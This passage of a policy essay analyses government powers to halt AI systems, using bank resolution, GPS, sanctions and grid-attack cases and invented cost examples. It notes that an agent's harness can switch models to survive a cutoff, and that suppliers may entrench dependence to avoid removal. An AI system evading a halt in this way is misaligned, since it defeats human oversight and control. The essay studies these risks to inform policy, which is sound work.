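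Others thought these risks were manageable. *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), which the finance ministry commissioned from the Expert Group on Banking Stability, reports that most of the foreign officials and private institutions interviewed rated the danger of a financial crisis considerably lower than the Swiss authorities did. Thirteen large investors told the Financial Stability Board that markets had expected a resolution. But none of these people would have had to answer for a crisis, and they gave their opinions after markets had calmed. The expert group accepted that a more pessimistic view was defensible, but complained that the authorities had never justified their choice in detail.

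It is also unclear what would have happened if UBS had walked away. According to the Financial Stability Board, FINMA says it would have ordered the resolution that Sunday. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), which draws on 79 hearings, could not determine whether the authorities would have chosen resolution, temporary public ownership, a forced sale or bankruptcy. They seemed not to have agreed on a fallback plan. FINMA had the legal power to order a resolution alone, but only the central bank could supply the cash to make it work. The committee that brought together FINMA, the central bank and the finance ministry kept no minutes of its meetings between 17 and 19 March, which would have been the best evidence of why the authorities held back.

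The unused power still had some effect. On Saturday night Credit Suisse called UBS's terms unacceptable. On Sunday morning officials told its chairman that without a deal the bank would have to be liquidated, and Credit Suisse accepted a deal that afternoon. (The parliamentary committee's English summary also refers to "liquidation plans" where others write of resolution, so the officials may have meant the restructuring that FINMA had prepared.) But Credit Suisse also had some bargaining power. UBS had first offered 1 billion francs, and officials increased the state's guarantees to get a better price.

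No single explanation of disuse fits the case perfectly. There was an emergency, and the threat worked on Credit Suisse, but the officials also thought a resolution too risky compared with the available takeover. Depositors kept their money. UBS gave up the state guarantees in August 2023, and the government earned about 200 million francs in fees. The only promise the officials broke was that shareholders of a failed bank would lose everything.

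Breaking that promise may make the power harder to use next time. Several people told the expert group that some foreign supervisors had become less confident that Switzerland would be able and willing to resolve UBS. A full bail-in of UBS would involve about 100 billion francs of bonds, compared with 57 billion at Credit Suisse, and no other large Swiss bank is left to buy UBS.

### Banco Popular: a power that authorities used

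European authorities had used their power over a failing bank almost six years earlier. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank concluded that Banco Popular, a Spanish bank rapidly running short of cash, was "failing or likely to fail". The next day the Single Resolution Board (2017), the European Union body responsible for such cases, sold it to Santander for one euro. Before the sale, the board wrote down and converted the bank's capital instruments, according to *EBA acknowledges notification on the resolution action taken by the SRB* (2017). Banco Popular continued to operate as part of Santander, and no public money was involved.

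Both banks were taken over by a stronger rival, so having a buyer does not explain why only one of them went through resolution. The Single Resolution Board could impose losses and sell the bank in one operation. Swiss authorities had prepared a bail-in that would have left Credit Suisse independent, and had not planned to transfer a bank of that size and complexity to a buyer within a resolution. When a buyer appeared, they had to choose between using the resolution power and selling the bank. The Financial Stability Board concludes that authorities should prepare several tools and ways to combine them. A regulator whose only plan for an AI system is to switch it off completely may end up in the same position as FINMA, the Swiss regulator.

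Banco Popular was also smaller than Credit Suisse, and it did not fail during an international banking scare. But the scare alone cannot explain why officials held back with Credit Suisse, because American authorities took over Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank that same March, with little planning to draw on. They let shareholders lose their money but made an exception to protect depositors above the insurance limit, because they feared that runs would spread to similar banks. Authorities used their power on the smaller banks but not on the global one, as step 5 predicts. However, Credit Suisse is the only global bank in the comparison, and Swiss officials had an alternative that worked.

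### Whether suppliers gain by being hard to remove

If regulators are reluctant to shut down an AI system that customers depend on heavily, its supplier has a reason to increase that dependence. An AI company could give discounts to hospitals that drop their second supplier, or make it hard to export records to a rival's system. It could also encourage customers to fine-tune its model, since Kim found that fine-tuned programs took far more code to move. Customers may want some of this anyway. Fine-tuned models often work better, so a regulator could not infer from the fine-tuning that the supplier was trying to make itself impossible to remove.

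Swiss banking shows that large firms can gain protection long before anyone has to decide whether to rescue them. According to the parliamentary committee, the government made concessions to the large banks after 2015, partly to keep them competitive, although FINMA and the central bank raised concerns about financial stability. In 2016 the Financial Stability Board recommended that countries arrange public funding for banks in resolution. FINMA and the central bank wanted this in place by 2018, but the bill was still before parliament in December 2024. The lack of funding made a resolution harder to carry out, so the government had to create the funding by emergency decree in March 2023.

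But being hard to remove did not save Credit Suisse as an independent company, though its services survived. Investors were not counting on a rescue either, since the bank's riskiest bonds, with a face value of about 16 billion francs, were worth roughly 5 billion on the Friday before the takeover. Similarly, the Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic about seven more months but was also one of the reasons officials wanted to replace Claude.

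An AI supplier can hope that nobody will remove its system suddenly, even if it cannot expect to keep its customers for good. This protection is useful to the supplier, especially if it expects to release a better model within the year. But it is bad for the public, because an emergency would require sudden removal.

### False reassurance

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act object that a shutdown power on paper could reassure the public and displace other precautions. Swiss bank regulation offers a similar case. FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023) found that the large Swiss banks met its requirements for global resolvability at the end of 2022. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its planning just months before its rescue. The marks may have been deserved, since the Financial Stability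 Board also thought the plan could have worked. But they measured whether the authorities could resolve the bank, and a depositor could easily have read them as a sign that the authorities would do so, or that the bank was healthy.

Some officials seem to have been reassured as well. In the government's 2017 risk report, they lowered the expected frequency of a systemically important bank becoming insolvent from once every 3 to 10 years to once every 10 to 50. They didn't raise it again until February 2023. All the countermeasures they listed between 2015 and 2022 came from the rules on too-big-to-fail banks. Because the risk was already on the list, they gave it no specific attention under the separate system for spotting crises 12 to 18 months ahead.

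This looks like displacement, but the parliamentary committee does not claim that the resolution powers caused it. Banks also held more capital than in 2008, which was a good reason to worry less. It is harder to defend the public statements of December 2022, when the finance minister and the head of the central bank both backed Credit Suisse's new strategy, although members of the crisis committee they sat on had thought a turnaround unlikely since late November.

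The power also led to precautions that would not otherwise have existed. Banks had to issue bonds that could absorb losses, and regulators had to rehearse with their foreign counterparts and learn to value a failing bank within days. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, said in a statement quoted by Swissinfo that the authorities had options in March 2023 that "simply did not exist ten years ago". Most of these precautions came from the duties that accompanied the power. A law that let a minister halt an AI system but required nobody to prepare for it would offer the same reassurance without the precautions.

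### Where AI systems differ from banks

Resolution is milder than shutting down an AI system, because it is meant to keep a bank's important services running. The closest equivalent to a shutdown is liquidating the bank, which the expert group thinks authorities should avoid whenever possible. Swiss officials held back from using resolution, the milder of their two powers, which makes the precedent more worrying for anyone relying on a shutdown power.

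The remedy Swiss authorities chose instead, a sale to UBS, may not be available for AI. Credit Suisse was still well capitalised when customers fled, so UBS's better reputation could fix the problem. Selling an AI model to a more reputable company would help if the danger came from the old operator's carelessness, but not if it came from the model itself.

Central banks can create the money that a failing bank runs out of. The Swiss central bank provided 168 billion francs of liquidity during the 2023 rescue of Credit Suisse. If AI systems were shut down, no institution could supply thousands of practised radiologists or grid operators over a weekend, so a halt could do more lasting damage than a bank's failure.

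The largest difference is that a bank failure comes with a deadline. Customers withdraw their money until the bank cannot pay, and officials have to act before markets reopen. On 15 March the Swiss authorities gave themselves until Sunday evening. A dangerous AI system may keep reading scans or approving loans well, and satisfied users have no reason to leave it. Somebody then has to decide when to halt it, and on any given day it will seem possible to wait.

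The autumn of 2022 is probably a better guide to that situation than the weekend in March. The Swiss cabinet scheduled an emergency meeting on Credit Suisse for 4 November, but the finance minister had it cancelled two days before, partly on the grounds that things had settled somewhat. Customers withdrew about 130 billion francs between October and 22 December. Swissinfo's *Parliamentary inquiry on Credit Suisse collapse blames mismanagement* reports the committee's view that the authorities could have intervened that autumn if they had all had the same information. The authorities worked on four scenarios through January and February, and were still calculating what each would cost when the second run began.

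## Partial halts and selective halts

A regulator who won't switch an AI system off may still be willing to switch off part of it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to restrict access to their models, throttle them, suspend them or shut them down, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe possible switches at each layer of the technology that AI runs on. Most partial halts do one of four things:

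- *Slow the system.* A bank's AI system might approve 100 payments an hour instead of 100,000, so that staff can check them.
- *Remove one capability.* The developer blocks one kind of request, or takes away a tool such as internet access, and leaves the rest running.
- *Cut off some users or regions.*
- *Return to an older version.*

Each kind of partial halt suits a different kind of fault. Slowing a system helps when harm builds up over thousands of small actions, but not when a single action could cause a disaster. Taking away internet access may stop an agent from breaking into other companies' computers, but it won't stop a model from recommending the wrong dose of a drug. Cutting off users makes sense when particular people are misusing the system, and going back to an older version helps if an update introduced the fault.

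The regulator also needs an operator who can carry out the partial halt. The Fable 5 order applied only to foreign users, but it became a total halt in effect because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing for businesses, notes that cutting off access is simplest when a system runs in a data centre. It is harder when the software runs on the customer's own machines, because the supplier needs a way to reach them and the customer may tamper with it. A developer might therefore return its online users to last month's version in an afternoon while copies on a hospital's own servers stayed unchanged.

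### What a smaller halt costs

Partial halts can stay worthwhile long after a full halt would do more harm than it prevents. In the second invented example from the section on when a decision-maker would halt, a full halt at a dependence of 200 does 2,000 of harm, more than the 1,100 at stake.

Suppose the holder halts only a fifth of the system's work, which accounts for a dependence of 40, and the damage from halting follows the same curve (0.05*D²). The halt then does 80 units of damage. If all the danger comes from that fifth, the threshold probability is about 7 percent. If the danger is spread evenly, the halt averts only 220 units of harm, but the threshold is still only 36 percent. The partial halt does so little damage because four-fifths of the system is still running, so people and machines are available to help.

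The holder might halt the whole system by halting one part at a time. Five halts of one fifth each would cost 400 in total, provided the users in each fifth found another way of working before the next halt began. The Pentagon removed Claude gradually for much the same reason. But halting in stages takes time, and the copies still running could do their damage while the holder waited.

A holder who halts only the first fifth may achieve very little. If the danger is spread evenly and 40 percent likely, the expected harm falls only from 440 to 352. The halt would still make the news, and the public might reasonably assume the regulator had dealt with the problem.

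### Graduated and selective halts

In a *graduated halt*, the size and location of the danger determine how much of the system stops. In a *selective halt*, whoever holds the shutdown power decides what to stop based on who will be harmed or whom they want to harm.

Suppose a regulator finds a fault in a model that lets outsiders trick it into handing over private records. The model's three customers are a large bank, a small hospital chain and an opposition party's election campaign. The regulator can accept losses of up to 70 from cutting customers off.

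| Customer | Expected harm if it keeps the model | Cost of cutting it off |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 60 | 50 |
| Hospital chain | 30 | 20 |
| Campaign | 10 | 5 |

Each halt is worthwhile on its own, but all three would cost 75, so the regulator can afford only two. The graduated halt cuts off the bank and the hospitals, which costs 70 and averts 90 of the 100 in expected harm.

A regulator who wanted to avoid trouble would cut off the hospitals and the campaign instead of the bank. That costs only 25, but it leaves 60 of the expected harm in place. The bank has lawyers, friends in the finance ministry and millions of customers who would notice if its services stopped. If the regulator answers to a government facing an election soon, disrupting the opposition's campaign may look like an advantage.

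The case is different if the trick works only through messages from strangers, which the hospitals and the campaign feed into the model and the bank does not. The expected harm from leaving the bank connected is then almost nothing, and the regulator should cut off only the hospitals and the campaign. This order could be worded identically to the selective one. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what evidence the regulator had and why it left the bank alone. It might also ask whether the regulator would have made the same choice if the campaign had belonged to the governing party.

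An honest regulator could still be misled into sparing the bank, because the bank will probably supply the estimate of what cutting it off would cost, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse. If the bank persuades the regulator that the cost is 66 instead of 50, cutting it off no longer appears worthwhile, and the regulator exempts the most dangerous customer while following the formula correctly.

### GPS: from a worldwide power to a regional one

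The United States once had the power to degrade satellite navigation for every civilian on Earth, and replaced it with one that works region by region. The Global Positioning System (GPS) began as a military system, and a feature called Selective Availability deliberately distorted its civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons accurately. The position reported by a civilian receiver shifted unpredictably by up to about 100 metres, and sometimes more, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). Military receivers could remove the distortion.

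Despite its name, the feature degraded GPS globally, and nobody could apply it to one region, according to the US government's own account, *Selective Availability*. It also ran almost all the time, so it was a standing restriction and only a loose parallel to an emergency halt.

By the mid-1990s, deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal no longer worked well. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a report by an expert committee, describes how users corrected the errors with differential GPS. A station at a precisely known location measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction to nearby receivers. Commercial and government services already offered accuracy of about a metre across most of the populated world, and civilian US agencies were building more of them.

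The Pentagon replied that enemies were more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill to use, and that its forces could jam or destroy the correction stations. The National Research Council thought such stations would be hard to find, because they were small, quick to install and able to broadcast at low power. It favoured jamming the civilian signal wherever US forces were fighting. Its committee recommended stopping the distortion immediately and removing the feature after three years, with the power to bring it back in the meantime.

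The restriction had inconvenienced even the US military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996) reports that the Pentagon switched it off during the 1991 Gulf War because many soldiers were carrying commercial receivers, some sent by their families.

In 1996 President Clinton committed the government to ending Selective Availability by 2006. It ended at midnight on 1 May 2000, and civilian GPS accuracy improved to between 10 and 20 metres. In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant defence secretary, said the military could now deny GPS in a particular area, but he wouldn't explain how. Asked about Kosovo, he suggested that denying GPS in the Balkans would cause no problem for users in Frankfurt or Athens.

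#### Whether civilian dependence ended it

Dependence on GPS was growing. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and forecast that the market would double within three years. Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000) notes that phone networks used GPS to synchronise their equipment. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton said that ending the restriction would best serve transport safety, science and commerce around the world.

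But the timing depended on the military. Money told reporters that the government would not stop degrading the signal "until we have an ability to deny it" to an enemy. The Pentagon had started planning the change in December 1998, and the last convincing test of regional denial took place shortly before the military's joint staff recommended the change in February 2000. The think tank RAND had advised the same order in 1996.

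Money had reason to present the decision as military, and some observers suspected other motives. Aviation Today lists theories that the government wanted to discourage Europe from building its rival Galileo system, strengthen its position at a radio conference that opened a week later, or help Vice President Al Gore's campaign. Money denied that the conference was the motive, and Jim Baker of the Commerce Department told the same briefing that foreign systems had not really driven the decision. The magazine also suggests that the military may have found it no longer needed the feature.

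The government probably wanted to end Selective Availability because civilians depended on GPS, and it could do so in 2000 because it was able to deny GPS regionally instead. The Pentagon gave up little, since the use of differential GPS had grown. In the notation used earlier, *C* was rising and *e* was falling for Selective Availability, while regional denial had a lower *C* and probably a higher *e*. This outcome is much better than step 5 of the argument predicts, because the government still had a usable power against the danger.

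Dependence may have done more to stop the restriction from coming back. Once civilians had the accurate signal, people could build products that needed it. On 17 September 2001, six days after the 11 September attacks, the government announced that it still had no intention of using Selective Availability again. When it invaded Iraq in March 2003, it said it could prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without disrupting civilians elsewhere. But these cases can't show how much dependence mattered, because distorting the signal would not have stopped the hijackers, and in Iraq the military could restrict GPS locally instead.

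The power to distort GPS signals caused problems even when it was unused. Aviation Today understood that the Pentagon had reserved the right to restore the distortion, so manufacturers had to keep complicated software to correct for it and find a way to test that software when no satellite was distorting its signal. Lopez, reporting for FlightGlobal in the 1990s on a study ordered by Congress, wrote that the distortion feature, Selective Availability, made foreigners doubt the American commitment to provide GPS indefinitely. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) explains that the purpose was to remove "a source of uncertainty" for civilian users.

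Regional denial is a graduated halt because officials can limit it to the area where the enemy is. Worldwide distortion inconvenienced everyone, including American farmers and boat owners. Regional denial mostly affects people who live near a war and cannot vote in American elections, so a president may use it more readily than worldwide distortion, even when the danger is the same.

### Nayara Energy: a halt aimed at one customer

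In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity. The services were ordinary business software, but the case shows what can happen when a supplier halts service to a single customer. On 18 July the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refinery of Nayara, which is partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, because of its links to Russia. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Microsoft acted to comply with the sanctions, and that Nayara complained of losing access to its own data although it had paid for its licences. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

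Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft continue the services. On 28 July 2025, in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, the judge summoned Microsoft to a hearing on 30 July but did not order it to restore anything. Microsoft had restored the services by the time of the hearing. The court closed the case that day, allowed Nayara to file again if necessary, and left both sides' legal claims open. On 6 August the court added that Nayara could put any grievances to Microsoft, which would have to address them.

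No judge therefore decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut Nayara off. *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (WorldECR, 2025) quotes an email in which Nayara claimed that the court had disposed of the petition "in favour of Nayara Energy", but the order doesn't support this.

Accounts of the damage also conflict. Nayara's lawyers told the judge that the company was "immensely prejudiced", but after Microsoft restored the services, the company said there had been no disruption to business continuity. It had reason to stress the harm in court and to reassure its customers afterwards. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports that the Indian company Rediff provided basic email in the meantime but could not recover messages and files stored with Microsoft. The refinery cut production, but Hydrocarbon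 Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to ship owners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

This was a selective halt, since nothing was wrong with the software and nobody accused Nayara of misusing it. The EU aimed its sanctions at particular companies. That does not make them improper, but it does mean we cannot infer from the halt how Microsoft would respond to a dangerous fault.

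Microsoft's reason for reversing its decision is unclear. It may have feared losing in court or concluded that the sanctions did not require the suspension. Nayara was a large company and had eleven lawyers at the second hearing. A small hospital chain might not have found a lawyer by then.

Halts like this may also change how other customers behave. Mondaq's briefing, written after the Fable 5 order, describes overreliance on foreign technology as increasingly risky, and most of the companies it addresses had done nothing to attract a halt. If some of them keep a second supplier in response, a selective halt could reduce dependence more than a regulator's warnings would.

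### When the remaining copies share the fault

A partial halt protects people if the fault lies in something the holder of the power can separate from the rest, such as one version, use or capability. If a hospital's new software recommends dangerous doses and the previous version did not, going back to the previous version removes the danger. If the previous version has the same fault, going back disrupts the hospital without removing the danger.

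When every copy of a model has the fault, the effect of halting only some of them depends on whether the harm grows in proportion to the number running. Halting half the copies of a model that sometimes approves fraudulent loans should prevent about half the fraud. But one copy is enough to cause some disasters. Suppose ten copies each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one does is 89 percent, and halting five copies only reduces it to 67 percent. If all ten would respond to the same trigger, halting nine does not reduce the risk.

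People may also keep a dangerous process going with a different model. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that directs it. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and if one company cuts off access to its model, the harness can switch to another company's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would certainly stop such an agent.

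Nguyen is probably right about certainty, but a regulator can often settle for less. A short program that depends on other companies' models stops working if all of those companies refuse to serve it, which is much easier to arrange than closing the internet. If the danger comes from an ability that only the newest model has, an agent that switches to a weaker model is less dangerous. Nguyen's point is strongest where many models share the ability, as Anthropic argued was the case with the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found.

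A regulator could find out how far a fault extends by running the same test on older versions and rival models. This takes time and requires somebody to have kept the older versions in working order, so in an emergency the regulator may have to guess. The cautious guess is that models which share most of their training share the fault, but acting on it means a much larger halt. A regulator unwilling to order a full halt has a strong motive to believe that the fault is confined to the models it can stop without serious disruption.

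### Whether dependence turns halts against the weak

As dependence grows, full halts become too damaging to use, and later so do halts that affect large banks or utilities. Whoever holds the power can still cut off customers whose losses few people would notice, or whom the government dislikes, so a power meant to protect everybody could become a tool against them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies, although he was not talking about dependence.

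The cases so far show at most parts of this process. Nayara was a disfavoured customer, but cutting it off was not a fallback from a plan to cut off all of Microsoft's customers. A judge found that the Pentagon wanted to make an example of Anthropic, but dependence on the company delayed its removal by months. Civilian dependence on GPS did help to replace a general power with a narrower one, but the government aimed the new power at enemy forces. The claim is still mostly a prediction from the formula.

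Defenders of partial halts can reply that a careful law would require narrow orders that a court can review, because officials should not take a system away from people it does not endanger. If a fault affects only the hospitals, cutting off the bank as well would be wasteful and possibly illegal. A narrow order is therefore not evidence of abuse, and a hospital that thinks the regulator has singled it out can ask a judge to examine the reasons.

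I find this reply convincing about the width of an order, but review mostly helps the people whom the order cuts off.

The hospitals and the campaign in the thought experiment can go to court. The bank will not complain about keeping its model, and its customers don't know they are at risk. A judge who asks only whether the fault endangered the hospitals will find that it did and uphold the order.

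A law could deal with this by making the regulator list every user known to share the fault and give a reason for each one it exempts from the halt. A regulator that spared the bank would then have to write down that the bank accounted for 60 of the 100 in expected harm. The list would also help attackers find targets, so the regulator might have to show it only to a court or auditor, in confidence, until the developer had repaired the model.

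Lawmakers have not settled such details. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Review also has to be quick. Nayara had a hearing within two days of the judge's first order. A campaign that lost its software in the week before an election would gain little from winning its case a month later.

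## Fallbacks that lower the cost of a halt

Step 2 of the argument claims that organisations gradually lose the means to work without AI. A *fallback* is another model, an older version, a reduced mode or a group of human workers that can take over after a halt. If organisations keep their fallbacks in working order, the halting cost need not rise with use, and a holder could still realistically halt a system that runs a hospital or a power grid.

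Suppose a halt would avert a harm of 1,100. If halting costs 400, it is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 36 percent. A fallback that cuts the cost to 100 lowers that threshold to 9 percent. How much the fallback reduces expected losses depends on how likely the danger is when someone has to decide.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Best choice and expected loss without the fallback | Best choice and expected loss with it | Saving |
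|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave running, 55 | Leave running, 55 | 0 |
| 20% | Leave running, 220 | Halt, 100 | 120 |
| 50% | Halt, 400 | Halt, 100 | 300 |

At 50 percent, the holder would order a halt even without the fallback, which just makes the halt less disruptive. At 20 percent, the fallback leads the holder to order a halt they otherwise wouldn't, and that effect is the one that matters for step 5.

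A fallback may also reduce the harm from a dangerous system, because part of that harm is the loss of its services, and the fallback can supply some of them. If the harm fell from 1,100 to 800, the threshold with the fallback would be 12.5 percent instead of 9 percent, still far below 36 percent.

The cost of a halt is *C* = *L* × *T* + *D*, where *L* is the daily loss of work, *T* is the number of days until something else takes over, and *D* is the one-off losses. Fallbacks differ in which of these they lower.

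### A second supplier already connected

To use a second supplier as a fallback, a firm needs a contract with another AI company and software that can send requests to either one. It also needs to know that the second model does the job. An insurer that puts a tenth of its claims through the second model every day knows that the login works and roughly how often the model makes mistakes. If a regulator halts the first model, the insurer sends the rest of its claims to the second.

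This mainly lowers *T*, perhaps from months to an hour, because the firm has done the slow work in advance. The Pentagon had relied on one model on its classified networks, so it had to do much of that work after the order to remove Claude.

Thousands of firms may turn to the same backup supplier at once, and it may not have enough computing capacity for them all. A firm can reserve capacity there, but then it pays for computers it hardly uses. Engineers also improve their prompts for the main model every week and neglect those for the backup, so after a year the backup may give much worse answers than it did when they set it up.

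Smaller firms are less likely to have this fallback. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that large companies can invest in a wide range of models, while smaller ones probably depend on the same few. A firm also cannot expect its main supplier to compensate it. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend, without liability for customers' losses, any service that the law prohibits.

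### An older version kept running

Going back to a model's previous version can be even quicker, because the firm was using it last month and the firm's prompts probably still work. *T* is then close to zero, and *L* is only the difference in quality between the two versions. Fable 5's customers had this fallback.

Mondaq advises businesses to consider using older models from the start. It reasons that governments are more likely to shut down new and powerful models, and that older ones often do the job as well for less money. This is probably good advice for tasks like sorting invoices, but a firm that needs the newest model's abilities would accept worse results every day to avoid a disruption that may never come.

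An older version of a model does not help if the halt covers all of the supplier's models or if the older version has the same fault. The supplier may also retire it. A firm can avoid that risk by downloading a model and running it on its own machines, which it has to buy and maintain.

Even an older version that is kept running becomes less useful as a fallback over time. Suppose a software company replaces a model that can work unsupervised for an hour with one that can do so for a day, and reorganises its teams around the new model. In the first week, going back would be a nuisance. A year later, the company may no longer have the people to check and restart the older model every hour, so it could not go back.

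### A reduced mode

In a reduced mode, the system does less, usually under the control of simpler software. For example, a water company might use an AI system to adjust its pumps every few minutes so that they use electricity when it is cheap. An ordinary controller can keep the reservoir between two fixed levels. If somebody halts the AI system, the controller takes over and the company pays more for electricity, but people still have water. The fallback lowers *L*. It also lowers *D*, because pumps that drop to a known setting are less likely to cause an accident than pumps that stop.

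The simpler software can become inadequate if the company changes the rest of the water system. Suppose the AI system manages the water so well that the company closes one of its two reservoirs. Fixed levels that were safe with two reservoirs may leave the town without water with only one. The software would still pass a test on a night when demand is low, and the company might discover the problem only during a heatwave.

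Many partial halts need a reduced mode too. A regulator cannot limit a bank's AI system to recommending loans rather than approving them unless the bank's software has a setting for that.

### People working by hand

Human workers lower *L* by the work they can do each day. They are also the fallback least likely to share a fault with the AI system. But they are slow, and they may be out of practice, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study seem to have been within three months. Once they have left, replacing them takes years. The best-known case of people taking over from a failed control system comes from Ukraine.

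At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity distributor in the Chernivtsi region saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers at substations. Intruders who had been in the company's network for months were using the operators' own controls. Within about half an hour they had attacked two more distributors.

The cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. The study reports at least 27 disconnected substations, with more suspected. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, puts the number above 50.

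The intruders also tried to prevent recovery. They overwrote the software in the devices that carry commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators who regained control of their computers still could not close the breakers remotely. They wiped hard drives, cut the backup power to phone systems, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

Operators took their control systems offline, and the companies sent engineers to run the substations by hand. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, restored its substations after three hours. At another, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, some 80,000 customers lost power for six hours, NDTV reported.

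Manual operation was possible because the Ukrainian grid's design let a person override the remote controls and close a breaker on site, according to course notes from LMU (2026). The companies must also have had enough people who knew how to do this within driving distance of several dozen substations.

Staff ended the blackout in hours, but repairing the control systems took far longer. More than two months later, the distributors were still running the substations by hand. The alert on the attack from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes them as still "under constrained operations" after the power came back. *T* was therefore over two months, but for customers *L* fell to almost nothing the same evening. The companies paid the remaining cost, in wages and driving. An official deciding on a halt would find that much easier to accept than two months of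 blackouts.

The distributors also halted control systems they relied on when their operators took them offline. The power was already out by then, so disconnecting the systems did little further harm. E-ISAC and SANS recommend that other utilities prepare to do the same deliberately, by cutting off sections of their networks to "inhibit automated control and activate manual operations only". A utility that could respond to hackers this way could probably also obey an order to halt an AI system that controlled its breakers.

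This is encouraging for utilities like the Ukrainian ones, but it would be a mistake to generalise far from it. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a very small share of consumers, and they warn that a similar attack might do different damage in another country. An engineer can close a breaker and leave it closed, but would have no comparable way to take over from an AI system that was adjusting thousands of batteries and solar panels every few seconds.

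### What the rules require

According to the European Central Bank, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms in the European Union to plan for losing a technology supplier since January 2025. The act covers digital services in general, so it should normally apply to an AI model that a bank rents from an outside company for an important part of its business.

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions, and these must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". Firms must identify alternatives and be able to move the work to another supplier or take it back in-house without disrupting their business or giving clients a worse service. Article 29 requires them to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier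 is "not easily substitutable" and whether they already buy other critical services from it or a closely connected company. They only have to weigh these points, so a bank may still sign with a supplier it could not replace.

Article 30 requires contracts for these services to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing them while the firm moves away. This would help a bank that had months to leave, as the Pentagon did. In an emergency halt, the government would forbid the supplier to continue, leaving the bank with only the contingency measures that Article 28 also requires.

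Firms have to test these plans themselves. A supplementary regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), requires the tests to assess whether a firm can keep its critical functions going. According to the consultancy KPMG, supervisors' inspectors have already visited firms in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece, where they examine exit strategies, among other things. EY, another consultancy, reports that supervisors found every firm they inspected had started a DORA programme, but that putting it into practice "frequently lags behind policy updates". Consultancies gain from firms' worries because they sell help with compliance, but this finding is plausible for a law in its first years.

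The rules for power stations, waterworks and factories are weaker. CISA and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

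In its guidance, CISA tells operators to ensure they have "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" control. It also tells them to set thresholds for returning a plant to its non-AI systems, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI system in their emergency procedures. CISA wants contracts to specify when AI features can be switched off and to give that control to the operator instead of the vendor. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

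The agencies' guidance covers reduced modes and manual work better than DORA does, since DORA is mostly about suppliers. But "all actions taken under this document are voluntary", so the guidance assigns nobody to check whether a utility has followed it. Electricity companies in many countries face binding reliability rules, and a regulator could add this guidance to them. The AI Kill Switch Act also contains a backup duty, covered in the section on automatic halts and shutdown laws.

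### Why fallbacks need rehearsing

A fallback that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. Passwords expire, the one engineer who knew the procedure retires, and the spare model's supplier changes its software. If a fallback has a 50 percent chance of working, and the halt costs the full 400 when it fails, the expected cost of halting is 250 and the threshold is 23 percent. If regular drills raise the chance to 90 percent, the expected cost falls to 130 and the threshold to 12 percent.

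A drill also gives the holder of the power information about the effects of a halt. A minister who doesn't know whether hospitals can manage without a system may well assume they can't, and leave it on unless the danger is at least 36 percent likely. After a two-day drill, hospitals can tell the minister how long the queues became.

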